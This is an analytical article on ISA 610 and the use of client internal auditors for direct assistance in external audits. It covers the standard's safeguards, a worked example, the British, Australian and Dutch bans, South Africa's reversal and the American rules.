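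Limits on tasks reduce the harm a biased helper could do, but they don't make the helper less biased. Matching documents takes little judgement, yet Farid could still accept an unsigned delivery note or leave out a January refund that shows the December sale was never genuine. His motives, such as his bonus or his prospects at the wholesaler, are the same for simple tasks as for difficult ones.

### How much help is too much

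Even if each task is acceptable, the total may be excessive. Paragraph 32 therefore requires the firm to consider direct assistance together with any completed internal audit work it plans to use, and to evaluate whether it would still be sufficiently involved in the audit, given that it alone is responsible for the opinion.

The firm would probably pass on the customer balances alone. It does the document work on 48 balances itself, or 40 if it relies on the October results for the other eight. It also writes to all 100 customers and evaluates the provision. But if it also plans to rely on internal audit's completed work on stock, payroll and purchasing, a reviewer might ask what evidence the firm has gathered itself in the rest of the audit.

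ISA 610 gives no percentage or other threshold for sufficient involvement. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce but could mislead, because 52 sets of delivery notes may matter less to an opinion than one decision about a provision. Without one, though, a firm under pressure to reduce its fee can nearly always argue that it is still sufficiently involved. IESBA reports that one supporter of its new definition still worried that external auditors would use internal auditors more often to complete their work.

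When the firm gives an overview of the audit to "those charged with governance", it must also explain the nature and extent of the planned direct assistance, so that both sides understand the amount is not excessive (paragraph 31). Those charged with governance are the people who oversee the company, such as its board or audit committee. For the wholesaler, the firm would tell the audit committee that Farid and Helen will check documents for 52 customer balances, and that Farid will also check the ageing report.

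Paragraphs 31 and 32 both guard against overuse, and the conversation is also meant to protect the audit's appearance of independence. They cannot do much about the individual helper's motives. An internal auditor has the same employer whether she does 5% of the audit or 50%, although less of the audit depends on her if she does 5%.

### The two written agreements

Before the work starts, the firm needs two agreements in writing (paragraph 33).

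The company has to agree that its internal auditors may follow the external auditor's instructions and that it will not intervene in the work they do for that auditor. This addresses the intimidation threat. If the head of sales tells Farid to leave an important customer alone, Farid can point to the wholesaler's signed promise. If the firm finds out, it also has a clear sign of trouble, which it might not have had with an informal understanding.

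An "authorized representative" of the company signs the agreement. The standard does not require that person to be a director on the audit committee, so the finance director could presumably sign, even though he prepares the accounts under audit. The agreement also covers only intervention in the work. Farid would still know in January that the wholesaler will decide on his promotion in June, and this could influence him even if nobody there mentions it.

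In the other agreement, the internal auditors promise to keep specific matters confidential when the external auditor tells them to, and to inform the external auditor of any threat to their objectivity. In the example, the firm could instruct Farid and Helen not to tell credit control which balances it has chosen, so that nobody there can tidy up the paperwork in advance. The promise about threats also covers any that arise after the earlier questions, so if credit control offers Farid a job in February, he has to tell the firm.

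This agreement helps with the familiarity threat, because it gives an internal auditor a reason to refuse when a colleague asks what the auditors are looking at. It helps less with self-interest, because the person with the conflict has to report it. Farid may honestly believe that a job offer won't affect his work, and so see nothing to report.

### Supervision and checking back

The firm directs, supervises and reviews the internal auditors' work in a way that takes account of their lack of independence, the judgement and risk involved, and its evaluation of the individuals (paragraph 34). It generally supervises them more closely than its own staff (paragraph A40).

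The standard leaves the details to the auditor. For the 52 balances, the firm might write down exactly what counts as proof of delivery and tell Farid and Helen to copy every document they rely on. It might also ask them to report every difference, so they don't have to decide which ones matter. Paragraph A41 suggests reminding internal auditors to raise any accounting or auditing issues they come across.

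The firm then reviews the internal auditors' working papers. It must be satisfied that they have gathered enough appropriate evidence to support the conclusions based on their work. For some of the work, it also has to check back to the underlying audit evidence (paragraph 34(b)). Here that means looking at the invoices, delivery notes and bank entries themselves, not only at a sheet on which Farid ticked them off.

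The requirement to check back is less demanding than the equivalent rule for completed work, under which the external auditor has to reperform some of the procedures. Paragraph A30 defines reperformance as carrying them out independently. An external auditor who checks back may simply look at the delivery note that Farid found, while one who reperforms the test might search the delivery records herself and find a second note recording that the customer sent the goods back. The lighter rule makes some sense because the external auditor has designed and supervised the work in direct assistance. But if an internal auditor leaves out an awkward document, the documents that remain in the file may all look fine.

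The standard does not fix how much the firm must check. Suppose it chooses 12 of the 52 balances at random, and Farid has wrongly approved three of the 52. Assume also that checking a wrong balance always reveals the mistake. The probability that the firm misses all three is

40/52 × 39/51 × 38/50 ≈ 0.45,

so it has about a 55% chance of finding at least one. If Farid has wrongly approved only one balance, the chance is 12 in 52, or about 23%. To have at least a 90% chance of finding one of three, the firm would have to check 28 balances. That is more than half of the work it handed over, and much of the saving would be gone.

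An actual audit firm would do better than these figures suggest, because it would include the largest balances and those of customers who had not replied to its letters, rather than choosing all 12 at random. The letters are also a check on Farid, since he has no control over them. If he accepts a debt of £46,000 and the restaurant replies that it owes £41,000, the firm will see the difference without opening his working papers. The danger is greatest where a customer doesn't reply and the firm has only the internal auditors' document work.

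If the firm finds a mistake, it has to consider the cause. Under paragraph 35 it must stay alert for signs that its original evaluation of the internal auditors no longer holds. One overlooked credit note may be an ordinary slip, but if Farid has overlooked three, all for customers of the same sales manager, the firm should probably stop using him and retest the 52 balances itself.

Supervision and review address all four threats to some extent, because supervisors and reviewers look for slanted results whatever the cause. They are probably the strongest safeguard against biased evidence that reaches the file. They are less effective when an internal auditor leaves something unrecorded, and they depend on the reviewer having enough time. A firm that used direct assistance because it was short of staff in January may also be short of senior staff to review the work.

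### The audit file

Paragraph 37 specifies what the external auditor has to keep in its audit file:

- its evaluation of the internal auditors' competence and of any threats to their objectivity
- the reasons for its decision about the nature and extent of their work
- who reviewed the work, when, and how extensively
- both written agreements
- the working papers that the internal auditors prepared

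For the wholesaler, the file would explain why the firm judged Farid objective despite his bonus, if the firm considered the bonus. It would also contain the reasons for giving him and Helen 52 balances, and the reviewer's record of checking 12 of them.

Documentation lets an outsider examine whether the firm applied the other safeguards, though it doesn't address any particular threat itself. When South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA) decided to permit direct assistance, it warned auditors that their compliance with ISA 610 would be subject to inspection. A firm that expects an inspector to read its reasoning has more reason to think carefully about an internal auditor's family ties. But the inspector sees only what the firm knew and wrote down, so Ruth's undisclosed marriage would not be in the file.

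Shareholders and banks don't see the file either, and ISA 610 does not require the firm to mention direct assistance in its published audit report. Someone who reads the wholesaler's accounts may have no way of knowing that two of its employees tested part of the customer debts. Leaving it out avoids alarming readers over what may be a small part of the audit, but it also stops them from deciding for themselves whether the arrangement matters.

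### If internal audit reports to the finance director

Now suppose the internal auditors report to the finance director instead of the audit committee. The director prepares the accounts, decides on the provision and sets Farid's bonus. A large error in the customer balances would embarrass the director and reduce the year's profit.

Under paragraph A13, such a reporting line is a significant threat unless other arrangements make up for it. The IAASB wrote that paragraph about completed work, but paragraph A32 refers the auditor to the same underlying factors for direct assistance. The same reasoning should therefore apply, although the standard does not say so.

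If nothing offsets the finance director's influence, Farid and Helen face a significant threat to their objectivity. Paragraph 28 then excludes them both, so they can work on none of the 52 balances. Checking 40 balances instead of 12 wouldn't allow the firm to use them, because the exclusion applies before the firm decides on tasks or supervision. If the firm used them anyway, they would count as members of the engagement team, and the firm would also breach the independence rules.

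The outcome could be different if the finance director managed the internal auditors only on routine matters, the audit committee approved their pay and appointments and met them without him, and nobody restricted what they could tell the external auditor. The IAASB lists arrangements like these in paragraph A7. Together they might reduce the threat enough for the firm to use Farid and Helen, perhaps for 20 balances with half of them checked. The standard doesn't prescribe these numbers, but it requires the firm to take the remaining threat into account when deciding how much work to assign and how closely to supervise it.

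IESBA records a suggestion that, if direct assistance were allowed at all in audits of listed companies and other public interest entities, one safeguard might be to have internal audit report directly to the audit committee. ISA 610 is less strict and treats the reporting line as one factor among several, for listed and unlisted companies alike. A firm can therefore consider how a company works in practice, but it must judge from outside how much influence a finance director has over his own staff.

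The reporting line also affects the eight balances from October. If the internal audit department's position does not adequately support its objectivity, paragraph 16 prevents the external auditor from using the department's completed work. The firm's own staff would then have to test all 100 balances.

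## Why the United Kingdom and Australia banned the practice

British auditors could use direct assistance before the IAASB had any rule on it. The British edition of the old ISA 610 contained extra guidance that allowed it in certain circumstances, with safeguards. The FRC argued for tighter international rules on internal audit, with some success according to ACCA, and in May 2012 it proposed to adopt the resulting rules. Nine months later it decided to ban direct assistance. Australia also banned it in November 2013.

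### The British change of position

In the 2012 consultation, the FRC proposed the IAASB's new texts with very few British additions. It shaded the paragraphs on direct assistance grey because the IESBA had not yet decided who belonged to the engagement team. It asked whether respondents accepted direct assistance in the limited areas the draft described, and whether Britain should adopt these paragraphs even if the IAASB dropped them. ACCA accepted the practice on those terms but preferred to wait for the final international text, so that British standards wouldn't change twice in a short time. It also opposed national additions unless British or Irish conditions made them necessary.

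Other respondents seem to have agreed about direct assistance. The Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy, the professional body for public sector accountants, wrote in its letter *Further consultation on timing of prohibiting the use of internal auditors* (2013) that the FRC had acknowledged its ban went against the view of almost everyone who responded in 2012.

The FRC announced its decision on 11 February 2013, the day before the IAASB met in Brussels to approve the new ISA 610, although the Australian staff paper from that week dates the announcement a day later. In its press release (FRC, 2013), the FRC argued briefly that using internal auditors as members of the engagement team is contrary to the principle of independence, so auditors should no longer do it. The FRC's Audit and Assurance Council had given its board the same advice.

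Nick Land, who chaired the council and sat on the board, argued that direct assistance puts some of the audit in the hands of people who are not independent of the company, whereas shareholders generally expect external auditors to be "seen to be free from threats to their independence". To permit it, the FRC would have to agree to "lower independence standards for some members of the audit engagement team". Land objected to having two standards of independence within one audit. He did not claim that internal auditors do poor work or that external auditors supervise them badly.

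The FRC then held a second consultation, open until 12 April. It had already decided on the ban, so it asked how common direct assistance was, how much the ban would add to the cost of audits, whether the ban would affect audit quality, and whether auditors would have enough time to prepare. It proposed that the ban apply to audits of periods ending on or after 15 March 2014. CIPFA pointed out that the 2013–14 reporting year had already begun for most public bodies, and that internal auditors might be testing transactions for the external auditor throughout the year. An external auditor who had planned on monthly tests by internal audit would have had to find other people to do them partway through the year.

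The FRC delayed the start of the ban by three months because auditors may plan their use of internal audit early in the financial year (FRC, 2013). It issued the ban on 19 June 2013 for periods ending on or after 15 June 2014. Under the first proposal, the ban would have covered a public body's accounts to 31 March 2014. Under the final version, for most organisations with a June year end, it first applied to the year that began on 1 July 2013, after the announcement.

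For a company with a December year end, the ban first applied to the audit of the 2014 accounts, as did the IAASB's rules on direct assistance elsewhere. The rest of the FRC's revised standard took effect on the same date as the ban, so British auditors did not have to follow the new rules on using work that internal auditors had already completed until six months after the IAASB had intended.

### Australia's decision

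The AUASB held roundtable discussions in March 2013, published a draft in August and issued its standard in November. The ban covers financial periods that begin on or after 1 January 2014, though auditors could adopt it earlier. Because the AUASB based its start date on when a period begins and the FRC on when it ends, the ban applied to Australian companies with a June year end a year later than to their British equivalents.

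The AUASB explained its reasons in *Basis for Conclusions ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). Internal auditors are not independent of the client, and the independence requirements for external auditors do not apply to them. A ban therefore reinforces auditor independence, which the board considered critical to audit quality. It also separates the responsibilities of internal and external auditors more clearly, guards against conflicts of interest and supports stakeholders' expectations of external auditors.

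Parts of the AUASB's text match the FRC's June announcement almost word for word. The AUASB had presumably read the announcement, so their agreement is weaker support for the conclusion than if each had reached it independently.

Unlike the FRC, which was withdrawing a permission, the AUASB believed that Australian auditors had never been permitted to use direct assistance. One of its two grounds was that the 2009 edition of its standard stated that it did not deal with direct assistance. This is weak evidence of a prohibition, because the old international standard contained the same statement and the IAASB considered it ambiguous.

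The AUASB also based its ban on the Australian ethics code. When the IESBA changed the international definition of the engagement team, Australia's ethics board, APESB, proposed to keep the old one. In a submission on the auditing draft, the Joint Accounting Bodies (2013), a group of Australian accountancy organisations, noted that APESB regarded internal auditors who give direct assistance as members of the team. If they are members, a firm that uses them breaches the code's independence rules. The IESBA had decided that the old definition did not include them. The Joint Accounting Bodies acknowledged that the Australian reading made the country's auditing and ethics rules consistent.

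The AUASB also saw little need for direct assistance. Anecdotal evidence suggested that it was uncommon in Australia, and a 2010 Treasury review indicated that people thought well of the quality of Australian audits. A comment that APESB received during its consultation described the practice as less widespread than in some other countries, and most common at large financial institutions. This evidence gives some support to the AUASB's conclusion that it had no reason to start permitting direct assistance, but the practice was too rare for the evidence to show that it lowers audit quality.

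### The objections

The best-known audit firm to object publicly was Ernst & Young. Hywel Ball, its head of assurance for the UK and Ireland, made three points in Accountancy Age's *FRC draws line between internal and external audit staff*. The people with a stake in companies had not been worried about direct assistance. Restricted use of it was "reasonably common" in British audits and had not impaired their quality. And the ban would make audits of companies with many locations harder to plan. (The article describes the ban as covering any help or guidance from internal audit, which is too broad. External auditors could still question internal auditors and use their completed work.)

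Ball was well placed to know how firms worked, but he gave no figures in the article, and his firm benefited from the practice. The FRC's announcements contain no example of a bad audit caused by direct assistance, so they don't contradict his claim that quality hadn't suffered. Even if he was right, Land's objection about independence would still apply.

The FRC's *Feedback Statement and Further consultation* (2017), a web page archiving the 2013 consultation, lists twelve responses. Eight are from audit firms: Baker Tilly, BDO, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Grant Thornton, KPMG, Mazars and PwC. The others are from CIPFA, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, its Scottish counterpart, and the National Audit Office, which audits central government. Six of the firms and the National Audit Office had supported the IESBA's new definition in 2012. Some of these seven may still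 have accepted a British ban, since they could want a workable international rule and also accept a stricter national one.

The FRC justified the ban largely by what shareholders expect. No investor group appears on the list, though the FRC may have learned investors' views in other ways. CIPFA's letter mentions concerns among investors, politicians, regulators and the media about whether auditors were independent and sceptical enough, especially at banks and large listed companies. According to Accountancy Age, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards accused auditors in the week of the June announcement of having been "cheerleaders" for banks' questionable reporting. The commission's report came out too late to explain the FRC's decision in February, but it shows how poor the profession's reputation was at the time.

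In its reply about timing, CIPFA questioned the ban itself. It accepted that the FRC should respond to investors, who ultimately pay for the audits of listed companies. But it doubted that people were as concerned about smaller companies, charities and public bodies, so it questioned whether the ban should cover every audit. This is a good objection, because a small charity has no shareholders whose expectations the FRC could protect. Its donors and lenders might also expect an independent audit, though. The FRC kept the ban for all audits under its standards.

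CIPFA reported that direct assistance was relatively rare in public sector audits, and that many auditors avoided it unless the savings clearly outweighed the extra work of reviewing the internal auditors. Where auditors did use it, CIPFA expected the ban to significantly affect the cost of the audit. Ball's description of the practice as "reasonably common" can also be true, because Ball was describing audit practice in general rather than audits of public bodies.

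Respondents in Australia raised similar points with the AUASB. One saw no reason to depart from the IAASB's view that safeguards would protect audit quality, and another thought a ban would not promote quality. Two feared higher costs, particularly for groups with subsidiaries in foreign countries that allowed direct assistance. IIA Australia, the internal auditors' professional body, also opposed the ban. In a late comment, *ED 02/13 Proposed Auditing Standard ASA 610 (Revised)* (2013), it argued for allowing direct assistance in appropriate circumstances.

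One Australian respondent worried that auditors would break the law without knowing it, since the Corporations Act requires them to follow the auditing standards. For example, a group might pay all its companies' suppliers from one office abroad, where the local auditor uses internal auditors to test the payments. The auditor of an Australian company in the group might then rely on the results without knowing who did the tests. The AUASB replied that it expected firms to have procedures for identifying such cases as far as possible and to avoid relying on the evidence. It expected the practical and commercial problems to affect relatively few audits, and promised guidance.

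### One audit, two standards of independence

Land's main argument assumes that internal auditors who give direct assistance are members of the engagement team. Eleven days before he made it, the IESBA had approved a definition that excludes them. Under that definition, every member of the team meets the same independence standard, so using internal auditors doesn't lower it. But the internal auditors would do the same work however the team was defined, so the definition can't settle whether someone who performs simple tests needs to be as independent as the partner who signs the opinion.

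There is a reasonable case against a ban. The damage a biased person can do depends on what she decides. Farid, the internal auditor at the wholesaler in the earlier example, was allowed to match invoices to delivery notes but not to judge whether the provision for unpaid debts was large enough. External auditors also rely on other people the client pays. CIPFA compared direct assistance with using evidence from management's experts, such as a surveyor who values the company's buildings, and with relying on the company's own controls after testing them.

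The comparison is imperfect because the auditor treats the surveyor's valuation as the client's evidence and tests it, whereas Farid's invoice matching is part of the auditor's test. CIPFA partly allowed for this by relying on simple tasks and close supervision to contain the risk.

The AUASB also argued that external auditors must by law meet requirements on independence, scepticism, judgement and competence, and that these do not apply to internal auditors who help them. This is true, but the external auditor remains responsible for the opinion. A regulator can therefore still act against a firm that relied on Farid carelessly, though it can't hold Farid himself to the same duties.

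A different comparison supports Land's position better. Suppose a trainee at the audit firm owns a few hundred pounds' worth of shares in the wholesaler. The independence rules keep her off the audit, even if she would only match invoices and a manager would check every one. If close supervision of simple work isn't enough to let her take part, it is hard to see why it should be enough for an internal auditor, whose whole salary comes from the wholesaler.

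A defender of direct assistance could argue that internal auditors have a professional duty of objectivity and often report to the audit committee, but the trainee has professional duties too. A better defence is probably that the firm can easily replace the trainee with a colleague but can't easily replace Farid's knowledge of the business. That knowledge is a reason to want his help, but it doesn't make him any more independent than she is.

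### Whether appearance is reason enough

The FRC and the AUASB both relied heavily on concerns about how direct assistance makes an audit look. A regulator could ban the practice for this reason even if it accepted that supervised internal auditors produce good evidence. The FRC referred to what shareholders generally expect, and the AUASB to the "actual and perceived integrity" of the audit. Neither the AUASB's Basis for Conclusions nor the two British announcements cite a survey of investors.

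Ball's claim that stakeholders had not been concerned is a weaker reply than it sounds, because audit reports need not mention direct assistance, so most shareholders could hardly have complained about it. Their silence would give Ball's claim some support if they knew of the practice in general and didn't mind, but Ball offered no evidence of that.

The IESBA's test of independence in appearance imagines an observer who takes the safeguards into account, so it doesn't depend on what actual shareholders know. Someone told only that the wholesaler's employees did part of the audit might well be alarmed, but might not be if also told that two of them matched documents for 52 customer balances, that the firm had questioned them about their interests, and that it wrote to the customers itself. On this test, appearance counts clearly against extensive direct assistance, but much less clearly against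 a small amount.

This test doesn't capture one advantage of a ban. Readers of the accounts need only know that the firm may not use the client's employees, whereas under the international rule they have to trust that the firm supervised Farid carefully. An inspector can also check whether a firm used the client's employees more easily than whether a threat to somebody's objectivity was "significant".

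The regulators could instead have required auditors to state in their reports how much internal auditors had contributed, and let shareholders decide for themselves whether they minded. Some shareholders would probably have read too much into the statement, and companies might have dropped the practice to avoid awkward questions. But disclosure would at least have produced some evidence of what shareholders thought, which both sides were short of.

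Appearance alone can therefore justify a ban where direct assistance has little benefit, as the AUASB believed was the case in Australia. Appearance is a less convincing reason where the practice saves a lot of money and readers have less cause to worry, as CIPFA roughly argued about audits outside the listed sector.

### What supervision can do about self-review

CIPFA held that thorough supervision and review by the external auditor directly addressed the risk to audit quality. This is largely right for careless mistakes. If an internal auditor misreads a date on a delivery note, a reviewer who looks at the note will see the mistake.

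Self-review is more difficult because it affects what people look for. If Farid's department approved the invoicing controls in spring and he now finds an invoice with two different prices, he may decide there is an innocent explanation and move on. His working paper will show a correct balance with a tick beside it. The reviewer has no reason to ask about the second price unless she checks that invoice herself.

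Besides supervision, the IAASB relied on a rule against internal auditors reviewing their own department's work, but that rule, read narrowly, would not cover the invoice with two prices.

A ban stops Farid from doing such tests for the external auditor, but the auditor may still rely on what his department found in spring. He or his colleagues may have overlooked something awkward in that work too.

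### Why the bans spare completed work

In October, Farid and his colleague Helen tested eight of the wholesaler's customer balances for internal audit, choosing the balances and the method themselves. Under either the British or the Australian ban, the audit firm may use these results if it evaluates the department and repeats some of the work. Oddly, it may not choose eight other balances in January, write instructions for testing them and have Farid do the tests under a manager's supervision.

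The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (2013) still includes the IAASB's requirements for both ways of using internal audit, so readers can compare them. The requirements on direct assistance no longer apply to British audits.

| Point of control | Completed work | Direct assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to test | Internal audit, though it may coordinate with the external auditor | External auditor |
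| Check on objectivity | The department's position and policies | Each internal auditor's interests and relationships |
| Interference by the company | No written promise required | Written promise not to intervene |
| Supervision during the work | Internal audit | External auditor |
| Checks afterwards | External auditor repeats some of the work | External auditor checks some of it against the underlying evidence |

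The external auditor has more control under direct assistance on every point except the last. If the aim is to keep biased evidence out of the audit, it seems strange to ban direct assistance and still allow the practice that gives the auditor less control. CIPFA came close to this argument but claimed only that the risks of the two practices were "not significantly different".

One reply is that the firm may be slower to find fault with work it controls. When it uses the October results, it is examining somebody else's work and has good reason to be suspicious. When it has planned the tests itself, a poor result also reflects on its own instructions and supervision. The rule that the auditor must repeat some completed work fits this view, because the auditor then has its own result to compare with the client's. This was probably part of what the FRC meant by a clearer division of responsibility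 between the two teams, though its announcements don't say so explicitly.

There is also a practical reason to ban direct assistance but not the use of internal audit's own work. Internal auditors do their own work whether or not the external auditor uses it, so banning its use would make external auditors disregard relevant evidence about the company and make clients pay for the same tests twice. A ban on direct assistance doesn't make auditors disregard any evidence, because those tests are done only at the external auditor's request.

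Fee pressure may be a third reason. A company that wants a cheaper audit could offer the firm another three internal auditors for January. It can't as easily supply more finished internal audit work, because the internal auditors have their own programme to complete.

This last difference is smaller in practice than it looks. The external auditor may take account of work that internal audit has planned but not yet done, and must discuss the planned use of that work with the department to coordinate. The wholesaler's internal audit department could therefore move its tests of customer balances from October to January because the external auditor would find them more useful then. If the tests remain part of internal audit's own programme, they count as completed work, so the ban doesn't apply and the firm would get much the same help as before without supervising it.

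These documents don't show how often this happens. If it is common, the British and Australian bans have partly replaced supervised work with unsupervised work, and the quality of the evidence may be slightly worse. If auditors have mostly sent their own staff instead, the bans have done what the regulators intended, at a higher cost. The Chartered IIA later complained that the British ban discourages internal and external auditors from cooperating at all.

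The distinction between direct assistance and completed work thus makes more sense as a rule about roles than as a rule about evidence. Land argued from the beginning that people who carry out the external audit should be independent of the company, but that people who are not may supply evidence for the audit. On that view, the amount of control does not matter. Someone who cares mainly about whether the customer balances are right will find the distinction hard to accept.

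### Whether the bans depart from ISA 610

Both bodies maintained that they had not diverged from the international standard. Some Australian respondents disagreed and told the AUASB that a ban would not comply with ISA 610 or with the board's own principles on keeping Australian standards close to the international ones.

The AUASB and the FRC both relied on the provision in ISA 610 for countries whose law or regulation prohibits direct assistance. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) states that the board's standards are legislative instruments, so the provision clearly applies in Australia. The FRC put its prohibition in the British auditing standard and treated that as enough to satisfy the provision.

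The bans are compatible with ISA 610 whether or not an auditing standard counts as law or regulation, because the international standard permits direct assistance but never requires it. An auditor who does all the work without the client's internal auditors breaks no rule in it, even if she does so because her regulator insists.

The respondents had a stronger argument about uniformity. International standards exist partly so that auditors in different countries follow the same rules, and a national ban works against this. In June, the FRC described the ban as going beyond the international standard, in the same announcement that denied any divergence. The AUASB's principles allow it to modify an international standard in the public interest if the standard does not fit practices considered appropriate in Australia. The board also relied on this rule, and so in effect accepted that it was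 modifying ISA 610. IIA Australia also objected to the loss of uniformity, citing the Australian government's preference for compliance with international standards.

The FRC left the unused paragraphs in the British standard and added paragraph 5-1, which makes them inapplicable. The AUASB removed them and put a note in each gap, because it thought the standard would be clearer without rules that nobody could use. A British auditor who turned straight to paragraph 27 would find instructions for assessing internal auditors who are to give direct assistance, and would have to know about paragraph 5-1 to realise that the instructions don't apply.

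## Which countries ban or allow it, and what happens in cross-border audits

The AUASB's *Internal Audit*, a May 2015 bulletin for auditors, lists 17 jurisdictions besides Australia that prohibited direct assistance: Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

All 17 are European, and all except Norway belonged to the European Union at the time. The list includes eight of the eleven countries whose audit regulators had jointly opposed the IESBA's new definition of the engagement team in 2012. The other three are the Czech Republic, Romania and Switzerland. They may have had no ban, or the AUASB may have left them out, since it presented the list as examples. It also omitted Ireland, although the FRC had put its ban into a standard for the United Kingdom and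 Ireland.

According to the AUASB, the Australian ban has no additional consequences for an Australian auditor who relies on an audit in one of the listed countries, because auditors there can't use direct assistance either. If the list is wrong about a country, an Australian auditor might fail to ask whether the auditors there used direct assistance. The AUASB cited no law or standard for any of the countries, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

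### The Netherlands

The Netherlands prohibits direct assistance. Its regulator, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM), opposed the practice in the IESBA's 2012 consultation. The professional magazine Accountant (2012) noted that the Dutch edition of ISA 610 already left it out. In June 2014 the members of the NBA, the Dutch accountancy body, voted for a stricter rule, and the finance minister approved it in July.

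The Dutch rule is Article 24a of the NBA's *Verordening accountantsorganisaties* (2014), an ordinance for audit firms. The Dutch auditing standard lists two ways of using internal auditors: (a) using their completed work and (b) direct assistance. Article 24a requires audit firms to ensure that their auditors use internal auditors' work in the way described under (a), but it doesn't mention direct assistance by name.

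Koopmans (2014), in *Minder directe ondersteuning, meer ‘steunen op’*, therefore described the change as strong discouragement rather than an explicit ban. The NBA's *Toelichting op Verordening accountantsorganisaties 2025*, the official explanation of a later ordinance, however, calls it a ban. "Ban" is the better description because the article leaves auditors no lawful way to use (b) in a statutory audit (one required by law).

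The stated reason for the rule was independence. The AFM argued that nobody could guarantee the external auditor's independence if the client employed the person helping with the audit, and the NBA put the rule in its chapter on independence. The rule first applied to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2015.

The Dutch rule still stands in 2026. The NBA's *Verordening accountantsorganisaties 2025* (2024) replaced the old ordinance but kept the rule as Article 9. The new ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025 for firms licensed to audit public interest entities and on 1 January 2026 for other licensed firms, which remained bound by Article 24a of the old ordinance until then. The Dutch rule does not cover voluntary audits, whereas the FRC's ban covers every audit under its standards.

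Before the ban in the Netherlands, direct assistance was fairly regular at larger companies with big internal audit departments, but it was not widespread. Joop Winterink, head of internal audit at the health insurer VGZ, told Koopmans that he usually lent three of his 24 auditors to the external auditor for about 400 to 600 hours. Trainees did much of this work because they needed audit experience to qualify. The postal company PostNL preferred to lend experienced people who knew its complex processes.

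Paul Grimmelikhuizen, who ran internal audit at PostNL, thought a ban unnecessary. He believed that internal auditors who help with the external audit have no interest in hiding anything from the external auditor, and that the AFM exaggerated the problem of loyalty. This is hard to accept where a finding would embarrass the internal auditors' own department or reduce their bonus. Marco van der Vegte, a board member at Deloitte, argued more cautiously that internal auditors mostly helped in areas without significant risks or complex judgements, such as fixed assets.

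Koopmans also found companies moving from direct assistance to completed work. The insurer VGZ, for example, was discussing with its external auditor whether internal audit could run extra tests on selected items in the accounts. The external auditor would then review those tests and perhaps do some of its own. Such tests count as completed work, so the ban doesn't apply to them. One example doesn't show how common these arrangements became, but companies were already considering them before the ban took effect.

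Small internal audit departments can't make this switch as easily. Their staff often also do advisory work or help the finance director improve the company's controls. Van der Vegte said Deloitte did not use the completed work of such departments because the advisory role affected their objectivity. Grimmelikhuizen replied that size alone doesn't determine whether a department is competent or impartial. If van der Vegte's experience is typical, the ban raises audit costs most at companies with small departments, relative to what internal audit used to contribute.

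### Luxembourg, France and Germany

Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, explicitly prohibits direct assistance in statutory audits under the ISAs in its *Luxembourg Supplement to International Standard on Auditing 610 (Revised 2013)*. The wording seems to come from Britain. The ban has the same paragraph number as the FRC's, 5-1, and a footnote refers to "ISA 610 (Revised June 2013)", the FRC's label for its own edition. The CSSF gives no reason for the ban in the supplement.

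The position in France is less clear. French auditors follow national standards, and the one on internal audit is the CNCC's *NEP-610. Prise de connaissance et utilisation des travaux de l'audit interne* (2007). It covers learning about a client's internal audit function and using its completed work, but neither permits nor bans direct assistance. The AUASB may have read this omission as a prohibition, much as it did with its own 2009 standard.

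The French ethics code's general wording is another possible basis for banning only direct assistance, but it isn't a secure one. As translated in French Business Law's *Code of Ethics for the Audit Profession*, the independence requirements apply to anyone who could directly or indirectly influence the outcome of an audit. An internal auditor who tests customer balances for the external auditor might be such a person, and as an employee of the client she couldn't meet the requirements. But internal auditors can also influence the outcome when the external auditor uses their completed work, which the French standard allows.

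France will soon have to take a clearer position on direct assistance. In 2026 the standards committee of H2A, the French audit regulator, begins to replace the national standards with French versions of the ISAs, according to its *Programme de travail 2026 de la commission de normalisation*. ISA 610 is among the first 20. The work will take several years, and the committee will change the texts where French or European law requires it. It will have to keep, remove or disable the paragraphs on direct assistance. In June 2026 the regulator's guidance, H2A (2026), still referred to the old standard.

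The German entry is the weakest of the three because its legal basis, stated reason and current status are all unconfirmed. Winterink told Koopmans that the countries around the Netherlands prohibited direct assistance. That would include Germany, but also Belgium, which isn't on the AUASB's list. Two German professional bodies opposed the IESBA's new definition in the international ethics code, but this doesn't show that Germany prohibited the practice. One of them, the Wirtschaftsprüferkammer, opened its letter, WPK (2012), by complaining about frequent amendments to the Code, an objection unrelated to independence.

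### South Africa's reversal

The board of South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, decided in February 2014 to prohibit direct assistance, but on 27 May it reversed that decision after considering the results of a wider consultation. IRBA's standards committee had asked for the consultation to find out how often and how extensively auditors used direct assistance. IRBA announced on 3 July that it would permit the practice.

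In March 2014 the government gazette published IRBA's revised code of conduct, which adopted the IESBA's exclusion of internal auditors from the engagement team. So by May, IRBA couldn't follow the AUASB in basing a ban on ethics rules.

IRBA's announcement contains no figures from the consultation and no reasons for the February decision. The board presumably learned that a ban would disrupt more audits than it had expected, but it might instead have learned that the practice was too limited to need one. The AUASB had treated the rarity of direct assistance in Australia as a reason not to permit it. A regulator can therefore use evidence of how common the practice is to support either policy, depending on whether it thinks the practice or the ban needs justifying.

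The permission came with conditions:

- Auditors must follow the detailed requirements of ISA 610.
- The partner in charge remains fully responsible for the audit.
- IRBA inspects audit files for compliance.
- Auditors should consider the consequences for clients that operate in countries with a ban.

The South African code also prohibits a firm from supplying both the internal and the external audit of the same client, so a firm cannot provide a client's internal auditors and then use them for direct assistance. The permission to use direct assistance applied to audits of periods ending on or after 15 December 2014, the date the IAASB set, and firms could adopt it earlier.

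### The United States

American auditors may use direct assistance for both listed and private companies, under separate standards. For listed companies, the standard is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2605*, which gives guidance on considering internal audit's work and on using internal auditors for direct assistance. The provision for direct assistance is in the opening paragraph. The latest confirmed amendment, to paragraph 19, applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, so most calendar-year companies first came under it in 2025.

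The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issues the auditing standards for private companies in the United States. Its standard *Using the Work of Internal Auditors* distinguishes between completed work and direct assistance, as ISA 610 does. A large American company may therefore plan its audit around help from its internal auditors, which causes difficulty when part of the group is in Australia.

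### How far a ban reaches

The texts of the bans differ on the work of component auditors abroad, the firms that examine a group's foreign subsidiaries for the group auditor.
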